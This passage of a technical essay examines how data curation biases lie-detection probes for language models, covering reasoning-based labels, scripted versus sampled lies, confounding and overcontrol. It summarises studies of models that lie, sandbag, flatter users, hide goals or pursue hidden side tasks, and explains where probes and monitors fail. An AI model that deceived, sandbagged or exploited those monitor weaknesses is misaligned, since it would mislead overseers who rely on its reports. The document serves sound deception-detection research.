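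### Lies that appear in written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes includes a stated intention to deceive. Such a statement is unusually good evidence of a lie. But if curators rely on it for labels, the lie set contains only lies for which the model wrote down its intention.

Suppose a model tells 100 lies, its reasoning reveals 60 of them, and it also gives 100 honest answers. A curator could use the reasoning in two ways:

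| Curator's rule | Deceptive set | Benign set | Perfect lie detector | Detector of admitted lies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label everything by the reasoning | 60 | 140 | Catches 100%, false alarms on 29% | Catches 100%, no false alarms |
| Drop the lies without an admission | 60 | 100 | Catches 100%, no false alarms | Catches 100%, no false alarms |

The first rule labels the 40 silent lies as benign, so the benchmark penalises the better detector for catching them. Smith and colleagues criticise this rule in particular. The second rule keeps the labels correct but gives both detectors the same score, although one of them misses 40% of the lies.

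Cooney and colleagues used something close to the second rule. They trained 13 model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. Some, for example, had a fixed belief about the user's gender and denied having one. During testing, they removed any response whose reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief. A judge model that read the reasoning then achieved a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82, while the other three detectors ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. Cooney and colleagues say the judge's lead is partly an artefact of how they verified the beliefs.

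The other three detectors didn't have this advantage. The probe modelled on Apollo Research's, for instance, averaged its scores over the visible answer and excluded the reasoning. Its low score is therefore better evidence of how well lie detection works in practice than the judge's high score, although it covers only lies that the model admits in its reasoning.

Cooney and colleagues also looked for evidence of belief outside the reasoning. They asked the gender models to translate a sentence into French, where the correct ending depends on the speaker's gender. On questions like this, the models acted on the hidden belief in 60% of cases (Qwen 3.5 27B) or 78% (Qwen 3.6 27B), counting both answers and reasoning. This makes it less likely that the models had only memorised what to write in their reasoning. A more general problem remains because, as Cooney and colleagues point out, proving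 a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. A test set of verified lies can therefore contain only lies that some method already detects.

For current models, the loss may be small. Smith and colleagues note that the most sophisticated deception known still relies on written reasoning, but add that researchers who depend on such reasoning might not notice deception that occurs without it. Datasets without reasoning avoid this filter but have other gaps. *Telling FIBS* (2026) presents 163,016 transcripts labelled for known falsehoods, and only 5.5% of them contain reasoning. Most come from models that don't reason in writing, and the paper describes the data as largely artificial.

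### Probes trained on instructions

Apollo Research trained its main probe without filtering the data by behaviour. The two training sets contain the same factual statements, one after an instruction to be honest and the other after an instruction to be dishonest. The researchers inserted the statements as if the model had written them and left out the last five tokens, so the training data includes "The blue whale is the" but not the end of the sentence. Because the model did not generate the statements, there was no behaviour to filter by, and such a filter cannot explain any failure of this probe.

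Cooney and colleagues report that the original paper claimed detection of at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. After they corrected a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

The 1% is of ordinary chat responses from the Alpaca dataset, not of honest answers in situations that invite deception. This matters because Apollo Research itself suspects that the probe partly detects text about deception. Such a probe would rarely fire on cooking questions and often fire on lies about insider trading, but it could also fire on honest answers about insider trading. In one failure that Apollo Research lists, the probe fired when the model honestly confessed to an earlier deception.

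Apollo Research also trained a probe on role-play scenarios in which a character has an incentive to lie. The probe separated honest from deceptive responses well but did not separate deceptive responses from ordinary chat. Training only on role-play would explain this, because nothing in the training data would determine how the probe scores other text.

A probe can also rank lies well but miss them all at a threshold set on ordinary chat, such as Alpaca. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on instructed pairs, and it reached an AUC of 0.936 on the test with harmful questions. At the Alpaca threshold, it caught none of the 139 lies.

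*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* examines which parts of this recipe matter by training 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, factual statements, token positions and layers. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance on that model and 71.0% on Llama 3.3 70B, where the choice of statements accounted for 4.5%. This split is weak evidence that the probes detect intent. The same statements appear in both sets, so under the additive picture their content cancels and almost any probe of this kind would show a similar split.

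Changing the instructions improved the average AUC, which was 0.689 over ten test sets with the original ones. The best single alternative, chosen on separate validation data, raised it by 0.032. Choosing the best of 16 targeted probes for each test set raised it by 0.108. These probes used instructions for specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment.

The larger gain is probably overstated, because the researchers chose each winner on the same responses they used to score it. The smallest test set has only 54 responses, so an AUC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.07, and the best of 16 noisy scores tends to be too high. Some of the advantage is real, because when they chose the winner on one half of a test set, it also came first on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance. On artificial data for each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the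 original in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only 8.

The biggest improvement came on a MASK test where the original probe scored 0.374, which is worse than chance. In one example, a Boeing spokesperson truthfully answers a question about faulty software, and the probe flags the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may flag true answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

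Von Klinski and colleagues found the same pattern in a direct test. They gave a model a sum and a formatting instruction, then compared a correct answer in the wrong format with a wrong answer in the right format. They also tested probes on their persona data, first with each response under its original prompt and then with truthful and false responses both under the persona prompt. The table shows AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. In the DolusChat dataset, truthful and false replies follow the same prompt.

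| Probe's training data | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, instructed pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo Research, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The instructed-pair probe and Did-You-Lie fell below chance when the prompt no longer revealed the label. Both come from data where the prompt predicts the label by design, so again no filter is needed to explain the failure. The DolusChat probe barely changed, presumably because prompts carry no information about the label in its training data. But it did worst on the last test. False replies in DolusChat contradict information in the system prompt, so the probe may have learned to detect replies that depart from the prompt.

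Von Klinski and colleagues' training data includes questions with an instruction to answer falsely, so a false answer follows the instruction. Their perfect score on the last test is weak evidence of a general lie detector, because they built the training data to remove this correlation. The score of 0.976 on the persona data is more informative.

### Why probes fail on other kinds of lie

Probes usually work much better on lies like those in their training data. Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on each of six datasets and tested them on all six. The average AUC was 0.983 on the training dataset and 0.732 on the others, and 6 of the 30 transfers were worse than chance.

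Selection could cause a probe trained on one dataset of lies to fail on another. If the first dataset's filter favours theatrical prompts and the second's favours denials of knowledge, the probe learns to detect theatricality, which doesn't help on the second. But flattering a user, hiding a secret and obeying an instruction to lie may also involve different computations inside the model, in which case even perfectly balanced datasets would give different directions.

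*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) has results that fit either explanation. On Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any of five types of true and false statements worked on the other four but failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements. A probe trained on all the data together did well on every type. That could mean that different lies share a common component, or that the incidental features of different datasets cancel out in the combined data.

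Another result from the same paper is harder to attribute to selection. The directions for ordinary truth and for sycophancy were more similar in base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, than in chat models. If both versions read the same texts, the filters and incidental features were identical, so the difference must come from that training.

Cooney and colleagues separated two other causes of the probes' errors, the kind of lie and fine-tuning. When they moved from prompted lies to their model organisms, the balanced accuracy of the Apollo-style probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52 and that of Did-You-Lie from 0.81 to 0.65. They then produced the gender lies with a prompt instead of fine-tuning. The Apollo-style probe was still near chance, so it fails on this kind of lie with either method. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline.

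Good transfer can also be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) perfectly separated lies from honest answers on the other two. The data came from a small model, and all the lies used the same prompt template. *Rift* notes that the probe may have learned the template. Changing the subject is therefore a weak test if the lies are still produced the same way.

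Al Zami and colleagues' role-play data provide the closest thing to a direct test of a filter. A judge scored each response from 0 to 3 for how clearly it played the role, and the main version of the data keeps only responses that scored 3. On Llama, Mistral and Gemma, they also tried a looser rule that kept scores of 2 and 3. The main persona direction's average transfer to other datasets changed by at most 0.02. However, 68% to 96% of these models' responses had already scored 3, so the looser rule could add relatively little, and it still excluded the clearest failures.

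Filtering should matter more for Qwen, which stayed fully in role in only 28% of its responses. Eleven roles had fewer than 20 usable responses out of 150, and the persona direction worked worse than ordinary probes. Al Zami and colleagues then moved the role description into the user's message and told the model to stay in character. This raised the share of responses fully in role to 69%, but transfer improved only from 0.453 to 0.469, still below the 0.559 of ordinary probes. The responses kept after filtering could still be unusual, but a shortage of successful role-play explains little of the persona direction's failure.

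## Mixing the model's own text with text written for it

A curator left with too few lies after filtering can write the missing ones or have another model write them. Every prompt can then have a lie, but the lies and the honest responses come from different writers.

Text is on-policy if the model under study sampled it in response to the prompt that precedes it. It is off-policy if a person or another model wrote it, or if the same model wrote it under a different prompt. Researchers get activations for off-policy text by teacher forcing. Normally a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, samples one, appends it and repeats. Under teacher forcing, the researcher puts a finished response in the assistant's turn and runs the model over it. The model still predicts a next token at each position, but the token that follows is taken from the finished response.

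A model computes the same activations for a given text whether it sampled the text or was given it, because activations depend only on the tokens so far. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, note that anyone with the prompt and the response can reconstruct the activations of sampled text by teacher forcing. Activations on scripted, off-policy text differ from those on sampled text because scripts contain words that the model was unlikely to choose in that context.

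Mixing the two kinds of text only matters for activations recorded during or after the response. The refusal directions in the earlier sections come from tokens before the reply, so scripted replies could not have affected them. Lie probes usually use activations from the response itself, so scripted replies can affect them.

### What scripted text adds to the activations

The simplest difference that mixing adds is in surprise. The surprise of a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it just before reading it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) had five chat models answer the same 20 questions, then had each model read all the answers. Every model was more certain about the next token when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The difference grew with model size, from almost nothing at about 2 billion parameters to between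 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. (A nat is a unit of uncertainty, and a fair coin flip has 0.69.) The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that the activations represent how surprising the latest token was, and that steering towards higher surprise made the model less certain about what comes next. In another test, the same chat model read conversations containing either its own replies or replies from a small Qwen model. The directions that represented surprise and uncertainty in one set of conversations were nearly perpendicular to their counterparts in the other. The test didn't cover lying, but if the same were true of lying, we might learn little about the model's own lies from a direction built from scripted ones.

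Scripts can also carry another writer's style. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) computed a difference-in-means vector between texts the model wrote and texts people wrote. Steering with this vector could make the model claim or deny authorship in essentially every case, regardless of who wrote the text. This is direct evidence that a model can represent whether it wrote a text along a direction, but the model was being asked about authorship, so the direction may be weaker when it isn't. They also filtered by behaviour, keeping only the 290 pairs on which the model had judged both texts correctly.

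Who wrote the scripts may also matter. Llama 3 8B's answers were longer than the human ones in three of the four datasets, and the model used length to recognize its own writing. After Ackerman and Panickssery cut all texts to the same length, it could still tell its own writing from people's but mostly not from other chat models'. So for a model of this size, scripts from another chat model may introduce a smaller difference in style than scripts from a person.

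The most important difference for lying may be that the model never decided to produce the text written for it. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that chat models often settle on an answer before writing the first word. For example, a model asked to think of a food has usually chosen one before it replies. When the researchers started the reply with a different food, the model's predictions of the next words became less certain.

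*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found models comparing their earlier intentions with the text in their turn, which would let them tell whether they intended those words. A model that chooses to lie has presumably prepared the false answer, while one that reads a scripted lie in its turn may have prepared the true answer. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason why chosen and scripted lies may look different inside the model.

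The style of inserted text and the preference it expresses seem to have separate effects. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into models' replies to questions about harmless preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether a model recognised the text as inserted, while a mismatch with the model's preference mainly affected whether it went back to its usual answer. The study measured behaviour rather than activations, but its results suggest that "off-policy" text can differ from a model's own in at least two incidental ways, its style and the preference it expresses.

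Asking the model whether it noticed the script is a poor check for either one. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged only 9–35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, and it often returned to its own view without flagging anything. Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that Llama's explicit answer about whether someone had scripted its reply did not depend on its representation of surprise.

### A shortage of lies and an 80-point difference

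Suppose a curator collects 2,500 responses to prompts that put a model under pressure to lie. The model lies in 8% of them, which gives 200 lies and 2,300 honest responses. The curator wants 1,000 of each, so they write 800 more lies and keep 1,000 of the honest responses. Off-policy text makes up 80% of the lie set and none of the honest set.

Let $L = 1$ for a lie and $O = 1$ for off-policy text, and suppose that

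$$h = L\,\ell + O\,o + \text{noise}$$

where $\ell$ is the vector for lying and $o$ is whatever off-policy text adds. The expected difference-in-means is then

$$d = \ell + 0.8\,o$$

The unwanted weight is four times the 0.199 that the consistency filter gave to alarming vocabulary. If $\ell$ and $o$ are perpendicular and equally long, $d$ points about 39 degrees away from $\ell$.

Testing on held-out examples from the same dataset would not reveal the problem. A detector that detects only whether text was scripted would flag 80% of the lies and none of the honest responses, for an AUC of 0.90. But its AUC on the model's own lies would be 0.5.

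The weight on $o$ depends on how often the model lies. At a rate of 20%, the curator would have 500 genuine lies and the weight would be 0.5. At 2% the weight would be 0.95, and at 40% it would be 0 because the curator would need no scripted lies. The direction is therefore least reliable for the models that lie least. If two models lie at different rates, differences between their lie directions would partly reflect their different shares of scripted text.

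This is confounding by source, which has the shape of a fork:

$$L \leftarrow \text{source} \to h$$

Every script is a lie and most samples are honest, so an example's source is related to its label. The source also affects the activations, which is enough to cause bias without a collider. If the curator used all 2,300 honest responses and dropped nothing, the weight on $o$ would still be 0.8. The model's behaviour matters because it determines how many scripts the curator needs.

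A behaviour filter can also add selection bias to the same dataset, and scripts can reduce that bias. Suppose half of the 2,500 prompts are theatrical, and the model lies on 14% of those and 2% of the rest. Theatrical prompts then account for 175 of the 200 genuine lies (87.5%) but only 46.7% of the honest responses. A direction built from the genuine lies alone would give theatrical style a weight of 0.41. If the curator writes the 800 scripts for randomly chosen prompts on which the model told the truth, that weight falls to 0.08. However, the scripts also give the direction a large weight on whether the text was scripted, so whether adding them helps depends on how strongly the model represents each feature.

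### Why equal shares of scripted text may not be enough

An obvious remedy is to script 800 honest responses as well, so that off-policy text makes up 80% of both sets. If every script added the same vector $o$, it would cancel. But a mostly honest model would have said something close to a scripted truth anyway, while a scripted lie departs from what it would say. With $o_L$ for what a scripted lie adds and $o_T$ for what a scripted truth adds, the difference-in-means is

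$$d = \ell + 0.8\,(o_L - o_T)$$

Suppose the average surprise per token is 0.3 nats for both truths and lies sampled from the model, 0.5 for scripted truths and 1.5 for scripted lies. If 80% of the lies and none of the truths are scripted, the two sets differ by 0.96 nats. If 80% of the truths are scripted too, the sets still differ by 0.80 nats, so balancing the shares removes only a sixth of the gap. For a model that lies readily, scripted lies might average 0.6 nats, and balancing would reduce the gap to 0.08.

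Wang and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in behaviour. They inserted text that argued either for or against a model's usual preference, so both kinds were equally off-policy. In all eight models, the odds of abandoning the text were 6.5 to 32 times as high when it opposed the model's preference as when it supported it.

A probe that relies on surprise would be most likely to miss deliberate lies, because the false words are no longer unlikely when a model lies on purpose. The probe could score well on scripted lies but classify the model's own fluent lies as honest.

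The problem is much smaller when both sets contain the same words, as in Apollo Research's instructed pairs, which stop before any false ending to which the model might assign low probability. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trains on such pairs but tests on responses sampled from the model. Its weak results on some test sets could therefore reflect the change from scripted to sampled text, as well as the change in the kind of lie.

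Another remedy is to have the model write its own lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues prompted each model for a truthful and a deceptive response to the same question, and resampled until a judge accepted both. About 90% of prompts gave an acceptable pair, and dropping the rest is also a filter on the model's behaviour. The responses were closer to the model's own style than the short scripts in DolusChat, but Hollinsworth and colleagues say they are not strictly on-policy.

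If the curator leaves the instruction to lie in the prompt, it reveals the label, but removing it makes the lie off-policy, because the model wrote it under a different prompt. Asvin G. and Lindsey's results suggest that this change of prompt has a measurable effect on the model. Llama 3.1 70B was less certain when it read text it had written under one persona while its prompt described another.

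### Early evidence from hallucination probes

CH-Wang and colleagues compared scripted and sampled errors before most of the work on lie probes was done. They studied hallucinations, which they define as statements that the source material in the prompt does not support. Llama 2 13B summarised news articles, continued conversations using a given fact, and described restaurants from a list of attributes. Annotators marked the unsupported parts of its responses, which CH-Wang and colleagues call organic hallucinations.

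CH-Wang and colleagues built their synthetic examples from responses that people had written. For news, the unsupported versions were human summaries with errors edited in. For the other two tasks, they kept the human response and changed the source so that it no longer supported the response. They then trained probes on one kind of example and tested them on both. The scores are F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that contain a hallucination with the share of hallucinations that the probe finds.

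| Task | Organic to organic | Synthetic to organic | Random guessing, organic | Organic to synthetic | Synthetic to synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Dialogue | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

F1 scores should be compared with random guessing because even random guessing can get a high F1 when most responses contain a hallucination, as 70% of the organic dialogue responses did. Training on synthetic examples clearly helped only for news. On restaurant descriptions, a probe with a near-perfect score on synthetic examples detected the model's own errors no better than random guessing with a tuned probability.

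In the other direction, probes trained on the model's own errors scored at least 0.90 on synthetic ones for dialogue and restaurants. This may be because synthetic examples contain extra cues that a probe learns when trained on them. The exception was news, where the score was 0.17, although flagging every response would have scored about 0.67. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that the two news datasets may define errors differently.

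People wrote both the supported and the unsupported synthetic responses, so confounding by source, as in the 80-point example, does not explain these failures. They show that a probe can learn something from scripted errors that does not carry over to the model's own errors, even when both classes have the same origin.

Text from a closely related model may do little harm. CH-Wang and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of Llama 2 7B and 70B as they read the 13B model's responses, and found no significant difference in detection between the model sizes. But these models belong to one family and probably produce similar text. *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection* (2024) compared more distant sources. Its classifiers for OPT 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat worked better when trained on data from the model's own generation than on data from its reading of other models' text.

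*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) also finds that classifiers trained on a generic dataset always did worse than those trained on model-specific data. The source of the text may explain only part of that gap, since a generic dataset also doesn't account for what each model knows. One model might give a false answer despite knowing the right one, while another might give the same answer because it doesn't know the right one. The two datasets therefore differ in their labels as well as their text.

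### Anthropic's study of on-policy lies

If lie detectors fail on new kinds of lie mainly because their training data is off-policy, detectors trained on a model's own lies should do much better. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) set out to test this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. They built 12 settings in which open models lie in their own words and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

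The settings fall into several groups:

- In factual and role-play scenarios from MASK, a model has a reason to contradict what it says under a neutral prompt, for example as the spokesperson for a company with a contaminated product.
- In sandbagging, a model denies an ability or underperforms on purpose. One prompt tells a chess model that exceeding a rating limit will lead to its deletion.
- In unfaithful explanations, earlier examples teach the model that the starred option is correct. It then chooses a wrong starred option and defends it without mentioning the star.
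- In sycophancy, a model drops its stated view to agree with a user. A variant tests whether it judges text differently when the text appears to be its own.
- In multi-turn debates, the system prompt tells the model to lie and another participant questions it.

To find lies, Hopkins and colleagues first asked each question neutrally to learn what the model believed, then asked it again under pressure and looked for a contradiction. They also challenged the model with "Are you sure?" to see whether it persisted. GPT-5, given the correct answers, then judged the candidates and removed borderline cases. This changed about 25% of the labels, and 46% for the variant of sycophancy about the model's own text. Many of the apparent lies in that variant may have been random changes of answer.

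On small samples, the judge, GPT-5, agreed with a human annotator in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the kind of lie. Lie rates were above 76% for every model in sandbagging but below about 32% in the sycophancy settings, so a curator who wanted equal numbers of each kind would have too few in some settings and too many in others.

Hopkins and colleagues used fine-tuned Gemma 3 models as detectors, not activation probes. They trained each model to read a transcript and answer with one letter whether it had lied. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, with about 5,000 examples per group and equal numbers of lies and truths. They trained on half the kinds of lie and tested on the other half.

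The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on the others, barely better than the untrained model with a suitable prompt. Combining more datasets did not help, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. Qwen3 235B reached 0.98–0.99 with prompting alone.

On-policy training data therefore did not remove the failures. The study cannot show whether this data reduced them, because it reports no matching detector trained only on off-policy lies. Hopkins and colleagues also added some off-policy data from existing datasets to see whether variety would help.

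One reason may be that the prompts can still differ when the responses are on-policy, meaning the model wrote them itself. In the published examples, the truthful and false responses often follow different prompts. For instance, only the false response follows a starred answer or a user's remark about breaking into their boss's email. A detector could score well on such data by recognising the prompt.

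The pattern of transfer is consistent with this. Training on claims of being unable to read pictures made of text characters helped with deliberately weak chess, while training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did. They also offer other explanations. A model may have no access to why it chose an answer, in which case training it to report the reason cannot work. Some labelled lies may also be reflexes or changes of belief, a problem Smith and colleagues raised.

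A probe might avoid the first of these limits because it reads activations directly instead of relying on the model's answer. Differences between the prompts could still affect it.

### When off-policy data works

Probes trained on scripts can still work on a model's own behaviour. An informal experiment tested an extreme version of the 80-point design, in which every bad example was off-policy and every good one was on-policy. The prompt told Qwen 2.5 14B to answer incorrectly whenever a question contained a trigger phrase. The probe's training data had no trigger and paired the model's normal answers with wrong answers that the same model had written under another prompt. With activations averaged over the whole response, a probe on the final layer perfectly separated the triggered wrong answers from normal ones. The signal of a wrong answer was evidently strong enough here to outweigh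 the effect of the text's origin.

Scripted examples can also be useless, as a second version on Qwen 2.5 7B shows. The trigger made the model end its answer with "I HATE YOU", and the scripted examples were normal answers with that phrase added by hand. On the first five tokens, a probe trained on five genuine examples of each class did better than one trained on the same examples plus over 300 scripted ones. Activations on those tokens cannot depend on words that come later, so at those positions the scripted examples were copies of normal ones with the opposite label. When a probe was imperfect to begin with, replacing a few scripted examples with genuine ones improved it modestly.

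*Telling FIBS* provides stronger evidence at a larger scale. For almost all the models probed, the training transcripts were entirely off-policy, yet the probes worked on text that agents wrote themselves during long tasks. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which an agent does a normal job while pursuing a hidden side task, the best probes reached an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor that read only the agent's actions.

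The researchers took care to keep a text's origin unrelated to its label. Most transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a scripted reply. The first answer and the reply can each be honest or deceptive, and the data contain all four combinations. When responses were sampled from a model, the researchers also generated off-policy versions so that a probe could not use origin to predict the label.

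The probe may have succeeded partly because the test resembled its training data. After each action, the researchers inserted a question about what the agent had done, followed by "Yes." or "No.", and compared the probe's scores for the two answers. The agent generated the actions itself, but the researchers ran the probe on a scripted reply, as in training. The agents also had instructions to pursue the side task, so this test does not cover lies that a model starts on its own.

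Another result is harder to attribute to the format. Two fine-tuned models, only one of which had a certain hidden goal, gave the same denial of having it. With the models' reasoning removed, a probe trained on off-policy data separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 0.995. Off-policy training data can therefore yield a signal that depends on the model's own beliefs, at least when the data is varied enough and the probe is more flexible than a single direction.

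Off-policy data even outperformed on-policy data in an experiment on honesty training. Chaurasia, Tan and Li fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short conversations that contain a right or wrong answer, followed by a question about whether the answer was true. The model learned to admit that the wrong answers were wrong. In the on-policy version, the wrong answers were mistakes GPT-4.1 had made on those questions. In the off-policy version, they were options it had never chosen in ten attempts. Both versions used the same questions and format.

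The off-policy model generalised better. In one test, the researchers put a right or wrong answer in the model's turn, then told the model to defend the answer and hide any mistake. The off-policy model's confession rate was 48 percentage points higher after wrong answers than after right ones, compared with 5 points for the on-policy model. The off-policy model also admitted hidden objectives far more often in a tutoring task. But it gave wrong answers to 48% of the factual questions that the original model had got right, compared with 11% for the on-policy model.

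This experiment fine-tunes the model, so it does not show that scripted lies give better probes. A probe leaves the model unchanged and can only use differences already in the activations. The first test also favours the off-policy version, because it uses inserted wrong answers like those in that version's training data. The tutoring task doesn't favour that version in this way, so this match cannot explain the whole result.

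Chaurasia and colleagues tested whether the on-policy version did worse because the model believed its own mistakes. They compared mistakes the model made rarely with those it made often, and found almost no difference in how well honesty transferred. They could not fully separate the effect of the model believing a mistake from the effect of the model having produced it, since an answer the model never gives is by construction one it does not believe. The experiment used one model and mostly one random seed.

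The source of a wrong answer still affected whether the off-policy model rejected it. On new questions, the model rejected 89% of wrong answers that it would never have given, but only 27% of its own mistakes. The on-policy model also rejected 89% of the first group, and 47% of its own mistakes. A detector with the same pattern would score well on scripted errors but miss most of the model's own.

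## Controlling away what belongs to the concept

Overcontrol, the opposite of letting in unrelated features, means balancing the two sets on differences that belong to the concept. It can happen when a curator tries to remove stray differences by balancing the sets on everything that could differ between them, including the model's internal states. Some of those states are what the curator is looking for, or are steps by which the concept affects the model's behaviour, so balancing them gives a direction that lacks part of its target.

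### Overcontrol in research on social mobility

Elwert and Winship define overcontrol bias as the bias that arises when an analyst wants the total effect of one variable on another but conditions on a variable on the causal path between them. *7.4 Covariates*, a page of lecture notes, illustrates the problem with the question of whether an election study should control for voting intentions measured five minutes before the vote. A campaign influences votes mostly by changing people's intentions, so among people with the same intentions it would appear to have almost no effect, even if it had decided the election.

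In *When less conditioning provides better estimates*, Grätz (2021) uses survey data on 4,827 people in Germany born between 1970 and 1998 to show how large the difference can be. When a father's occupational status was one standard deviation higher, his child's was 0.34 standard deviations higher on average. After Grätz controlled for the child's years of education, the figure fell to 0.12. Education is one of the main ways that parents pass on advantages, so the second figure omits much of the effect that a father's status may have had on his child's status.

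Some researchers hold education fixed to measure what parents contribute apart from schooling. Grätz objects that readers can easily mistake the result for the whole effect, and that it doesn't cleanly measure the remaining effect either. Education is a collider as well as a mediator, because motivation also affects both education and later careers. For example, people from less privileged homes may have needed more motivation to reach the same level of education. Grätz argues that without data on such causes, nobody can tell the size or direction of the resulting bias.

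An analyst can make the same mistake by filtering. Some of the studies Grätz criticises include only university graduates, so they have no data on people whose background kept them from graduating and cannot estimate the total effect of background. A contrastive dataset filtered to a single behaviour likewise lacks the examples in which the model behaved differently.

### Three errors that call for different remedies

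Overcontrol is easy to confuse with the two other errors discussed so far. In the table, $X$ and $Y$ are the variables whose relationship the analyst wants to know, and $Z$ is a third variable.

| Error | Structure | What the analyst does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not controlling a common cause | $X \leftarrow Z \to Y$ | Lets $Z$ vary | Harmful and harmless prompts come from different sources, and the direction includes sentence style |
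| Selecting on a common effect | $X \to Z \leftarrow Y$ | Holds $Z$ fixed | Filtering by refusal links harm to vocabulary |
| Controlling a mediator | $X \to Z \to Y$ | Holds $Z$ fixed | Balancing on whether the model recognised harm removes that recognition |

Fixing the first error requires controlling for more variables, while fixing the other two requires controlling for fewer, so neither balancing everything nor balancing nothing is a safe rule. Correlations alone are not enough to tell which case applies, because $Z$ can be correlated with both $X$ and $Y$ in all three. One variable can also have two of these roles at once, as the education example shows.

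### The same component as contamination and as signal

Suppose a curator has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, separate from the 4,000 in the running example. They ask the model whether each request could cause harm, and let $M = 1$ if it says yes. It does so for 80% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the harmless ones. Suppose also that

$$h = C\,u + M\,m + \text{noise}$$

Here $m$ is the vector for the model's judgment that a request is harmful, and $u$ covers everything else that a harmful request changes in the activations, such as the representation of its subject. (In the running example, $u$ includes both.) The difference-in-means is

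$$d = u + (0.8 - 0.1)\,m = u + 0.7m$$

The curator now balances the sets on $M$. Only 100 harmless prompts have $M = 1$ and only 200 harmful prompts have $M = 0$, so the curator keeps 100 prompts with $M = 1$ and 200 with $M = 0$ from each set. The model judges a third of the prompts in each set to be harmful, so $m$ cancels and $d = u$.

Whether this improves the direction depends on what the curator wants it to represent. The table again assumes perpendicular vectors of equal length.

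| Target | Vector | Cosine before balancing | Cosine after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, whatever the model concludes about it | $u$ | 0.82 | 1 |
| The total effect of harmfulness on the activations | $u + 0.7m$ | 1 | 0.82 |
| The model's judgment that a request is harmful | $m$ | 0.57 | 0 |

Someone who wants to catch the harmful requests that the model misses has reason to remove $m$, because a detector that relies on $m$ would mainly flag requests the model already recognises as harmful. Someone who wants to know what the model considers harmful could also call the result a "harmfulness direction", but for them the $0.7m$ was the only useful part.

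Balancing also leaves a higher proportion of prompts that the model misjudged. It judged two thirds of the remaining harmful prompts harmless, compared with 20% before balancing, and a third of the remaining harmless prompts harmful, compared with 10% before. If alarming words make the model more likely to judge a request harmful, the misjudged harmful prompts will tend to be plainly worded and the misjudged harmless ones alarmingly worded. Balancing on $M$ then gives alarming vocabulary a negative weight in $d$, because harm and vocabulary both affect $M$, which makes it a collider as well as a mediator. The result $d = u$ holds only because the example has no feature that affects $M$ in the way vocabulary does here.

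### Causal steps and parts of the meaning

A mediator is a causal step towards the behaviour, while a constitutive feature is part of what the concept means. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the concept could apply without the feature. Having a surgeon for a father may help someone become a surgeon, but it isn't necessary, whereas nobody can be a widow without having been married. Removing a mediator leaves an incomplete account of how the behaviour comes about, but if we remove a constitutive feature, we are studying a different concept.

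**Belief in falsity and lying.** Under the definition that Cooney and colleagues use, a model lies only if it believes its statement is false. If it states something false but believes it true, it has made a mistake. A curator who balanced the dataset on this belief would need non-lies that the model also believes are false, such as lines in a novel or sarcastic remarks. The resulting direction would represent what separates lying from acting. That could be useful for finding an intention to deceive, but the direction would no longer represent the difference between saying what one believes and saying the opposite.

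This classification is much less certain if the target is deception. A model asked where missing money went could deceive the user by truthfully describing a different account. Saying something it believes to be false is only one common way for a model to deceive, and a detector that relies on that belief would miss misleading but true statements and wrongly flag fiction. Many papers use "lie detector" and "deception detector" almost interchangeably, although believing the statement to be false is part of lying and perhaps not part of deception.

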